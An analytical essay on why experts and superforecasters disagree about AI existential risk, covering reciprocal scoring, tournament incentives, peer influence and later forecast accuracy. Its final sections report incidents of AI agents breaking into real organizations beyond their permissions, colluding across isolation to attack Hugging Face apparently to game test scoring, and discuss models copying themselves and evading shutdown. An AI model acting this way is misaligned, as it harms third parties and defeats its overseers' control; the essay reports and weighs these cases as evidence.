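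The preprint *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind reciprocal scoring. In its version, the organizers divide forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each forecaster gives one number, and the prize is larger the closer that number is to the other team's median, measured by squared distance. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully should do the same.

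To illustrate the main difficulty, Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modeling, they can win only by doing it too.

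This solution works only if everyone who studies the question expects others who study it to reach the same answer. That assumption fails for AI risk, because someone who has worked on AI safety for years knows that many intelligent people have read the same arguments and given much lower estimates.

Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' estimates worked well in two studies where this problem was smaller. In a randomized experiment, Karger and colleagues found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that felt accountable for neither. In the other study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and their forecasts converged. These superforecasters all came from one pool of people with strong records,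 whereas the 2022 tournament brought together two groups with different training.

The tournament also changed the method. Participants gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. An invented example shows what this rewards. Two experts predict the median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which turn out to be 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. For simplicity, the score is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points:

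| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Omar | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.5 |

Nora wins, although her own forecast is 20 times Omar's and far from both medians. If the discussion had convinced her to lower it to 5%, she would have won by the same margin. She has to understand how the superforecasters think to predict their answers, but she doesn't have to agree with them.

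Under the 2021 rule, with superforecasters as the other team, Nora would have had a reason to report 0.5%, her prediction of their median, while still believing 20%. She would have appeared to change her mind when she hadn't. Asking for her own forecast separately removed that temptation, but it also meant that no money depended on her own long-range forecast.

Reciprocal scoring also gives people little reason to use knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues discuss a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language. If the other team hasn't seen it, she earns more by ignoring it. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team had an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That may work for an article, but another team can't as easily acquire the judgment a specialist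 has built over years.

The persuasion bonuses were also one-sided, since an expert could earn money for persuading a superforecaster but not for being persuaded by one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds despite these bonuses, "even among the most active participants". That result isn't surprising if everyone in a discussion has a reason to argue but none to listen.

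The 2023 study suggests that better prizes in 2022 would not have shifted participants' estimates much. It paid participants by the hour, so nobody lost money by conceding a point. The organizers also asked them to look for evidence that would change their minds, yet neither group moved far. If the 2022 prizes had been the main obstacle, we would expect more movement without them, although the comparison is imperfect because the 2023 organizers deliberately recruited people who disagreed.

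### Fatigue and dropout

Experts dropped out of the tournament far more often than superforecasters did, despite the financial incentives. One reader of the results suggested that superforecasters already thought of themselves as people who spend their spare time on tournaments, which was a more unusual thing for an expert to do.

One participant stayed because he had made a commitment, wanted to see more forecasting in the world, and could earn money. Another contributed less than he had wanted because the work was demanding and he gradually lost interest. A third thought hard about his first forecasts but lost interest when nobody on his team, including him, started a discussion, and he asked to withdraw. He was skeptical about existential risk in general and found it tedious to reword the same doubt for about 60 questions. The questions reminded him of a "push poll", a survey meant to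 nudge people toward a view.

Some of those who stayed complained about their teammates. One said only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and the organizers seemed to have counted him as a superforecaster although he didn't consider himself one. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Peter McCluskey thought his discussions had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. But another participant found the best discussions came late.

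These accounts come from people who chose to comment online, so they may overrepresent the disappointed, but they make it plausible that some experts never properly considered the superforecasters' arguments in 2022. Fatigue is a much weaker explanation for 2023, when smaller groups had regular calls and could summarize most of each other's arguments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes this point in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). He estimates that participants in 2023 spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is no direct evidence either way.

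### Why people who predicted others well gave lower estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower, sometimes much lower, probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, from AI and other causes. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. For AI-caused extinction by 2050, the median was 0.08% among the top fifth of AI experts and 1.1% among all AI experts, though the top fifth was only five or six people.

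These people may simply have had better judgment. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed ways to identify skilled forecasters when outcomes are slow to arrive, and they list intersubjective measures, which score people against the judgments of others, as one of five main types. In a study reported in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made forecasts and also predicted what others would forecast. Scores based on the crowd's judgment identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. A crowd's average can be a steadier standard than a single event because luck affects events. For example, someone who correctly gives a 70% chance of rain will look wrong on about three days out of ten.

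But the crowd is a good standard only if it is roughly right, and nobody knows whether it is on AI risk in 2100. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues wanted people to treat intersubjective scores "warily" and trust them only where they had a demonstrated benefit, such as less noise, less bias or better prediction of real outcomes. In the tournament, superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts better than experts did. That advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from years of earlier discussions. On the 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

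The other explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. Someone who holds the most common view will then predict others well without any skill. The tournament had more superforecasters than AI experts, so low estimates of AI risk were the most common. Group size alone can't explain the result, though, because participants predicted each group separately. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. Someone who believed either figure and expected everyone to agree would have the same total error: zero for one group and 2.62 percentage points for the other.

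People further from the medians might not tie, and the result depends on how one measures distance. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.1%, another puts it at 10%, and each expects both groups to agree with them. Measured in percentage points, the total squared error is 8.5 for the first person and 141.5 for the second. With base-10 logarithms of the probabilities, the totals are 2.5 and 2.3, so the more worried person does slightly better. A score based on percentage points would therefore favor people with low estimates even if they understood others no better than anyone else did.

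Researchers could separate skill from this effect by scoring people only on how well they predicted others' forecasts about subjects unrelated to AI, such as renewable energy. If the best predictors on those subjects also gave lower estimates of AI risk, that would be much stronger evidence of better judgment. Without such a check, experts have little reason to lower their own estimates just because people who are good at predicting others' opinions gave lower ones.

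### When nobody can prove a forecast wrong

The tournament's organizers have offered fear of embarrassment as an explanation for participants' failure to converge. In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues write that this failure is less puzzling if participants were *boundedly rational*, meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts, than if they were ideal reasoners who carefully weighed faint clues about the distant future. One such shortcut is to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

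The prospect of being proved wrong normally keeps this habit in check. If forecasters predict that an AI system will pass a test next year, they will soon learn whether they were right, so they have a reason to look for signs that it won't. They have no such reason when they give a figure for 2100, because, in the article's words, "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". We would therefore expect people with strong views to make more extreme forecasts for more distant dates.

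Karger and colleagues report two findings that fit this account. Strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because the proponents' theory predicts the same pattern. The proponents expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022. An unbiased person who accepted this theory and expected such systems around 2045 could agree with a skeptic about 2024 and still give far more extreme forecasts for 2100. The experts and superforecasters did give similar forecasts of how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030, as both bias and the theory would predict.

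Whether a forecast counts as extreme also depends on the scale. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of the probability of extinction was far larger for 2030 than for 2100 as a ratio, but far larger for 2100 in percentage points. The 2025 finding is about the strongest proponents of AI risk, so these medians don't contradict it.

The theory of AI risk doesn't as easily explain the second finding, that proponents overestimated other people's concern. A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still know that most people disagree. The mistake would make proponents' own estimates seem less unusual than they were. But it could be another case of false consensus, or proponents could have expected their arguments to persuade more people than they did. Neither explanation requires the fear of embarrassment to fade with time.

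Some evidence suggests that accountability improves forecasts. In the 2021 experiment, the people who felt accountable for neither outcomes nor others' forecasts were the least accurate. But reciprocal scoring was supposed to provide that accountability for distant dates. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues wrote that teams could find out "in days, not decades" how well they had predicted one another's forecasts. If fading accountability still distorted the long-range estimates, reciprocal scoring was a poor substitute for the prospect of being proved wrong, possibly because it scored people on their predictions of others' forecasts rather than on their own beliefs.

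The explanation applies to superforecasters as well as worried experts. A superforecaster who gives 0.01% for 2100 won't face embarrassing feedback either, and is just as free to collect reasons for doubt. If fading accountability is the cause, it should make both groups less willing to move their estimates, so we can't use it to judge which group is closer to the truth.

An experiment could test this idea more directly by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants, before they make forecasts about 2100, that reviewers from both sides will examine their reasoning in public a month later. If strong proponents in that half gave lower estimates than those in the other half, the result would support the article's suggestion that accountability matters. If proponents in both halves gave similar estimates, their extreme forecasts would more likely reflect what they actually believe about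 AI.

### Careers, missions and reputations

People on each side suspect the other of having something to gain, but there is little evidence for this. The available data are about how people spend their time. According to a survey of the tournament's participants, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts therefore had a greater stake in the idea that the risks are serious, but the figures don't show that this affected their forecasts.

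A superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament argued, in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 results, that AI safety researchers have a strong motive to believe in the danger. He said that they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and that stories about averting an apocalypse give people a sense of meaning. He thought a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

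Another reader objected that the 2023 skeptics weren't neutral, because the institute had chosen them for their low estimates. The superforecaster accepted this, but replied that the larger and less selected group of 2022 hadn't changed its estimates much either. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics thought it was still informative that the skeptics' estimates had barely changed, since closer study could have revealed flaws in their earlier reasoning and raised their estimates by a few points. This exchange is about how much the skeptics' resistance counts as evidence, and it doesn't establish anyone's motives.

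The argument about careers also does not distinguish between two possibilities. Some people may give high estimates because they work on AI risk, but others may have chosen that work because their estimates were already high. The job distorts the forecast only in the first case, although people who chose the job out of concern may later find it painful to become less concerned. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to track people's estimates as they enter and leave the field.

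In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that tournament participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. This counts against a narrow version of the argument, in which experts exaggerate AI risk because they work in AI safety, since such a job gives them no reason to exaggerate the danger of nuclear war. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect regulators to respond. But a broader motive could produce the same pattern, because someone who identifies with the effort to prevent human extinction may want all such risks to seem important.

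Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. People listen to them because they have been right before, and a low estimate of extinction risk is safe to give because nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened. Prizes for extinction forecasts are unworkable for the same reason. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues note that rewards can strengthen motivation when they honor personal achievement, and they give the recognition of superforecasters as an example. The title could encourage careful work, but it could also make superforecasters wary of giving an estimate that their peers would find absurd. Nobody has measured either effect on estimates of AI risk.

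The fear of looking absurd may have affected worried participants too. One participant who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 22% suspected that many others had treated published estimates of around 10% as the most pessimistic view available, and hadn't wanted to seem "even crazier" by going above them. If this one person's guess is right, some experts who kept a moderate estimate would otherwise have given a higher one.

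Critics also say that superforecasters defer to one another. They belong to a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts together, which could explain why they predicted one another so well. According to one participant, some people in the tournament deferred to published estimates or to the group average, and about an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Joseph Carlsmith's calculation and filled in their own numbers. But the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were too far apart for them to have simply copied each other. A milder tendency to follow the group could still have pulled the middle estimates together without moving the outliers, which would be enough to affect the median.

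Loyalty to a team may also have kept experts from moving. One participant thought that the strong team identities in the tournament might have encouraged "tribal stubbornness", and that biases on both sides were a more important reason than fatigue for the lack of convergence. The organizers could test this by placing some experts in mixed teams from the start and comparing how much they moved with how much the other experts did.

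Personality may play a part too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed in 2023 that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned participants, and suggested that the skeptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The institute observed the working habits directly but did not test anyone's personality, and no evidence links these traits to accuracy about AI.

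### When people on one's own side change their minds

The clearest sign that groups matter comes from the 2023 study, which looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a sign of how strongly people's social and intellectual communities predict their beliefs about AI. It also said that motives unrelated to evidence might have contributed to the lack of agreement, but the study did not measure those motives.

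Following one's peers can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues will become much less worried by 2030 if the danger is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't, because reassuring evidence is more likely to turn up in a safer world. If her colleagues do become less worried, Bayes' rule gives

(0.25 × 0.10) / (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 10%

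If an expert's colleagues stop worrying, her estimate should fall from 25% to 10%, even if she hasn't yet heard their reasons. If they stay worried, it should rise to 30%. No one has pressured her; she has treated her colleagues' change of mind as a sign that they learned something.

This reasoning also explains why she might respond to her colleagues and not to the superforecasters. She already knew that many skilled forecasters gave low estimates, so hearing it again tells her little, but she learns something new when people who used to agree with her change their minds. She also trusts her colleagues to apply standards of evidence similar to her own, so whatever convinced them would probably convince her.

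Social pressure would lead to the same forecast for a different reason. An expert who stayed at 25% while everyone around her became less worried might lose standing, friends or invitations to collaborate. She might then lower her public estimate, or persuade herself that the arguments had always been weak. People seldom expect to give in to such pressure. Most participants who said their peers' views would move them were therefore probably thinking of those views as evidence, though they could be wrong about what would move them.

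The two explanations predict different behavior in some cases. If an expert learned from an anonymous poll that her colleagues had privately become less worried, she would have a reason to update without any pressure to conform. If they publicly lowered their estimates for reasons she had already examined and rejected, she would face strong pressure but have little new evidence. Researchers could describe both situations to participants, but a better test would be to observe how people respond when such changes actually happen.

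Even reasonable reliance on peers can keep a whole group of experts from changing their estimates. If each expert waits for trusted colleagues to move first, evidence that makes many of them slightly less worried in private may never affect anyone's stated estimate. Once a few respected people lower their stated estimates, others may quickly copy them and one another, and mistake the result for many independent judgments. An expert who sees ten colleagues lower their estimates would need to know how many examined the evidence themselves before counting them as ten separate reasons to do the same.

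## Have events since 2022 favored either group?

Events since 2022 have favored the experts on how fast AI would improve, but they haven't favored either group on how dangerous it will be. AI systems passed several difficult tests sooner than most tournament participants expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. But the people whose near-term forecasts proved most accurate were about as worried about 2100 as everyone else. A newer panel of superforecasters expects advanced AI about as soon as experts do but gives a lower chance of catastrophe.

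### The first 38 answers

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for forecasts on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. The questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The most surprising AI results came from four tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, at which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what then happened:

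| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favors the experts. For the Olympiad, the ratio is 3.7. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the outcomes were independent. But the same improvement in language models probably raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to underestimate all four results. If they count as a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of only about three.

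The organizers had earlier said that the groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. Both findings can be true if the groups had similar central forecasts but the experts thought very fast progress was more likely.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two of the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

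The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, in which case the experts' better AI forecasts were partly luck. A few questions in each field can't establish such a tendency, but they are a reason not to attribute the experts' whole advantage to a deeper understanding of AI.

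Across all subjects, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the third percentile of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Even the median of all participants' forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule. The questions favored these rules, since many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts "no nuclear attack this year" will usually be right without knowing anything about the size of the risk.

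### Near-term accuracy and worry about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. It was looking for signs that someone who forecasts the next few years well will also judge the rest of the century well, as people who defer to superforecasters on AI risk assume.

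This result weakens the case for trusting the forecasters. If skill at near-term forecasting led people to low estimates of AI risk, the most accurate participants should have been less worried than the rest, but they were not. Despite their record in geopolitics, the superforecasters were also not measurably more accurate than the experts on the resolved questions.

The result also weakens the claim that events have vindicated the experts, because correctly predicting how fast models will improve doesn't make someone right about whether people will keep control of them. Most of the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk remained even when both assumed AGI by 2070. Superforecasters could therefore concede that they underestimated the pace of AI progress, and most of their disagreement with the experts about extinction would remain.

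But 38 questions could easily have missed a modest link. Luck affects anyone's score on a short list of questions, and this noise hides part of any real correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Here, *reliability* is the share of the differences in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. Suppose it was 0.3 and the true correlation between skill and worry was also 0.3. The expected correlation in the data would then be about 0.16. With the 111 people who finished the tournament, a correlation must be at least about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the analysts would probably have missed it. If the true correlation were 0.6, the expected correlation in the data would be about 0.33, which they would probably have noticed. On these invented but plausible assumptions, the finding is evidence against a strong link between near-term accuracy and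 worry about 2100, but it provides little evidence about a weak one.

The outcomes also covered only about three years, so they cannot show whether someone who forecasts 2025 well would also forecast 2060 well. Few of the questions were ones on which AI could have surprised anyone, so the result mostly reflects accuracy on other subjects. A correlation between worry and accuracy on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would be even noisier because it would rest on a handful of related tests.

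*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, argues more generally that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. One of its writers advises the institute's expert panel and thinks highly of that work, so the criticism is not aimed at forecasting in general. The near-zero correlations fit this argument, since we would expect them if we can't learn much from anyone's near-term record about how good their estimate for 2100 is. We would also expect them if some people do judge the long run better but three years of data is too little to identify those people.

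### Later forecasts were also too slow

Both groups have continued to underestimate AI. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how large language models (LLMs) might affect the risk of epidemics. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

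Most of the experts had expected AI to reach such a threshold no earlier than 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had already reached it in early 2025. An expert who still accepted their own conditional forecast would therefore have had to raise their estimate of the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the annual risk stays constant, that raises the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years from 3% to 14%. However, the result bears only on the experts' forecasts of AI's abilities, and nobody has yet checked whether those abilities make an epidemic five times as likely.

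LEAP, the institute's regular survey panel, made a similar mistake. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest because the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

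In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AI timelines and is a member of LEAP. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

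Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that skeptics were wrong. But he says that he also expected slower progress than occurred. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September of that year. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

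People who worry about AI have done fairly well when forecasting a year ahead. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 volunteers predicted AI's progress during 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were close to the results on most of five technical benchmarks:

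| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Overestimating public concern matters, as does underestimating technical progress, because a forecast of catastrophe depends partly on how society responds to AI.

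The 421 volunteers were predicting one year ahead, compared with nearly three in the tournament, and many of them worked in AI. Their better results therefore don't show that worried people are better forecasters. Within the survey, those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. As in the tournament, near-term accuracy was little help in deciding whose longer-term view was right.

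### AGI by 2047 or by 2050

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The institute asked both groups when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, if that happened at all. In both groups, the median probability of such agreement before 2100 was 80%.

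The definition of AGI was demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

These dates assume AGI arrives this century, so they make it look nearer than the panelists expect. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who agreed but thought AGI had only an 80% chance of arriving this century would reach even odds around 2057. The two groups are best described as agreeing, since their dates differ by only three years and the experts' middle 50% range ran from 2039 to 2065.

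Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on a more immediate question, how soon AI could complete long software tasks. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest ones that AI models can complete at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. Both groups expected AI to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours in early May, while the survey was still open.

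We can't treat these answers as new forecasts from the tournament's participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes LEAP's methods, lists 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The tournament's AI specialists were a much smaller and narrower group. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, which covered many questions. Tournament participants could revise their forecasts over several months.

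The two groups of superforecasters are more alike. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified through the US intelligence competition that gave rise to the term, and the others through Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasting. Comparing the two groups should therefore give some indication of whether superforecasters' views have changed since 2022.

Superforecasters' estimates for AGI appear to have risen a lot since 2022. That year, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The five AI specialists who answered gave a median of 46%. A LEAP superforecaster who held both of that group's median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2047, about twice the superforecasters' 2022 median. The definitions differ, and the true change could be larger because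 a majority of a large panel might take longer than one philosopher to agree that AGI exists.

### Have any skeptics changed their minds?

The best evidence about changing views comes from people who answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards score 7 on this scale, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which reduced the gap by about half.

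The superforecasters moved toward the experts and changed their estimates more than the experts did. But about 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

A superforecaster could come to believe that AI will be more important without believing it will be more dangerous. For example, they could raise their answer on Silver's scale because they expect better medicine and faster economic growth. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

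Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 changed less. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% in the tournament and 2.4% in LEAP. This is surprising because LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI much earlier, and the tournament's superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction when told to assume AGI by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters may think AGI is less dangerous than the tournament's did, or the newer group may contain different people.

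The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.1%, up from 0.01% in 2022, even though about half of the time had already passed. That is a large change in log odds, but both figures are so close to zero that small differences in the question wording or the panel could account for much of it.

The experts' medians were lower in the newer panel. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives 2% for a catastrophe by 2050, compared with 5% in the tournament. As with the superforecasters, the change may only reflect a difference in who answered.

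LEAP's experts put the risk about five times higher if AI progress to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

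That disagreement resembles one in the 2023 study, in which skeptics expected society to respond to the danger. Governments have responded to some extent. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, though only after their release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions could support the skeptics' confidence in society's response, but they could also show that the models had become as dangerous as the experts feared.

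Some recent surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller harms. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 AI experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years from each of 18 types of AI risk. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these answers are weak evidence about whether experts have become more worried about AI killing a tenth of humanity.

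The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The institute then asked four leading models for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Their median estimate was 12.3%, which is higher than the median of either LEAP group and about five times the superforecasters' figure. Short-range accuracy is a weak reason to trust either the superforecasters' or the models' forecast for 2100, because it gives similar support to both. The models may also have picked up their estimates from people's published arguments, so their answers aren't fully independent evidence.

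### Has the dangerous-capability crux been met?

The best shared crux from the 2023 study is whether METR or a similar project will find by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. No such project has clearly found this yet, although AI systems have come closer than the skeptics seem to have expected.

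Several incidents in 2026 involved related behavior. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, had worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had tested an unreleased OpenAI model with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in more than a quarter of simulated runs.

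These cases show that AI agents can act beyond their permissions and get into other people's computers, which is relevant to acquiring resources because an AI could use those computers. But breaking into a system for the length of a test is different from keeping control of it, and none of these findings shows that a model copied itself and kept running against its developer's wishes. OpenAI contained its agents after it identified them, and the UK institute's result came from a simulation. The findings therefore do not meet the question's wording, even if evaluators would count the UK institute as a "similar project".

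OpenAI's risk ratings show growing concern about related abilities. Epoch AI reports that, under a framework OpenAI introduced in 2023, the risk from a model's ability to act independently rose from "low" to "medium" during 2025. The category covered behavior such as resisting shutdown and improving itself. But OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a "medium" rating doesn't establish that a model can do all three things the crux requires.

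The incidents bear on the argument about what AI systems might want. Skeptics had seen little reason to expect an AI to harm large numbers of people. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The concerned group's theory of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of harm in pursuit of an ordinary goal. The skeptics could fairly reply that breaking into a company to do well on a test is very far from killing people to gain power.

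The lack of a positive finding so far favors the skeptics only slightly. In 2023, the concerned group put the probability of such a finding by 2030 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 1%. If we spread those estimates evenly over the years to 2030, the probability of no finding by October 2026 is 88% under the concerned view and 99.5% under the skeptical view, which makes the lack of a finding only 1.13 times as likely under the skeptical view. The ratio is even closer to one if the concerned participants expected the danger to grow toward 2030, as seems likely.

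The incidents also suggest that 1% was too low, since AI systems have already shown parts of the required behavior with four years left. New forecasts from the 11 skeptics of 2023 would show whether they agree. The two groups' answers in 2023 suggest that they would remain far apart even after a positive finding.

### What 2030 can settle

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. On AI, the two groups differ most clearly on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does, that result will be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he does not, the result will be only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. An affirmation would therefore count much more against the superforecasters than its absence would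 count against the experts. The result also depends on one philosopher's judgment.

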